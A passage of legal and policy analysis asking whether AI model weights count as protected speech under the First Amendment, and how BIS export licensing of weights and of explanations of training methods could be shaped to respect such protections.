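Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Americans have a right to receive AI outputs and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. If that's right, customers who lost access to Fable in June may have had a good complaint. The argument is less helpful for an engineer who copies a weights file from one server to another and never reads any output. A developer could reply that the weights contain its editorial choices, so the file is expression too. That reply might persuade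 some judges, but it would also bring a lot of ordinary commercial data under the First Amendment.

Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate them to some extent. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that code is speech but adds that governments already regulate a lot of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considered the constitutional status of weights unclear but recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

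Such protections could include clear standards for approval, quick decisions, a chance to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. BIS's current process, with its long waits and partly explained refusals, would need major changes to provide them. Faster decisions and fuller reasons would help the 25 visa holders even if no court required them. Fuller reasons would also make the files better evidence, because they would show what the government had considered.

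The First Amendment objection gets much stronger if BIS controls more than the weights. To control everything a competitor would want to learn from the invented developer, BIS would also have to require licenses for explaining unpublished training methods. That would restrict conversations between colleagues, which look far more like speech than a file of numbers does. BIS could avoid most of this problem by controlling only the weights, but a foreign researcher without a license could still learn exactly how the company had trained the model.
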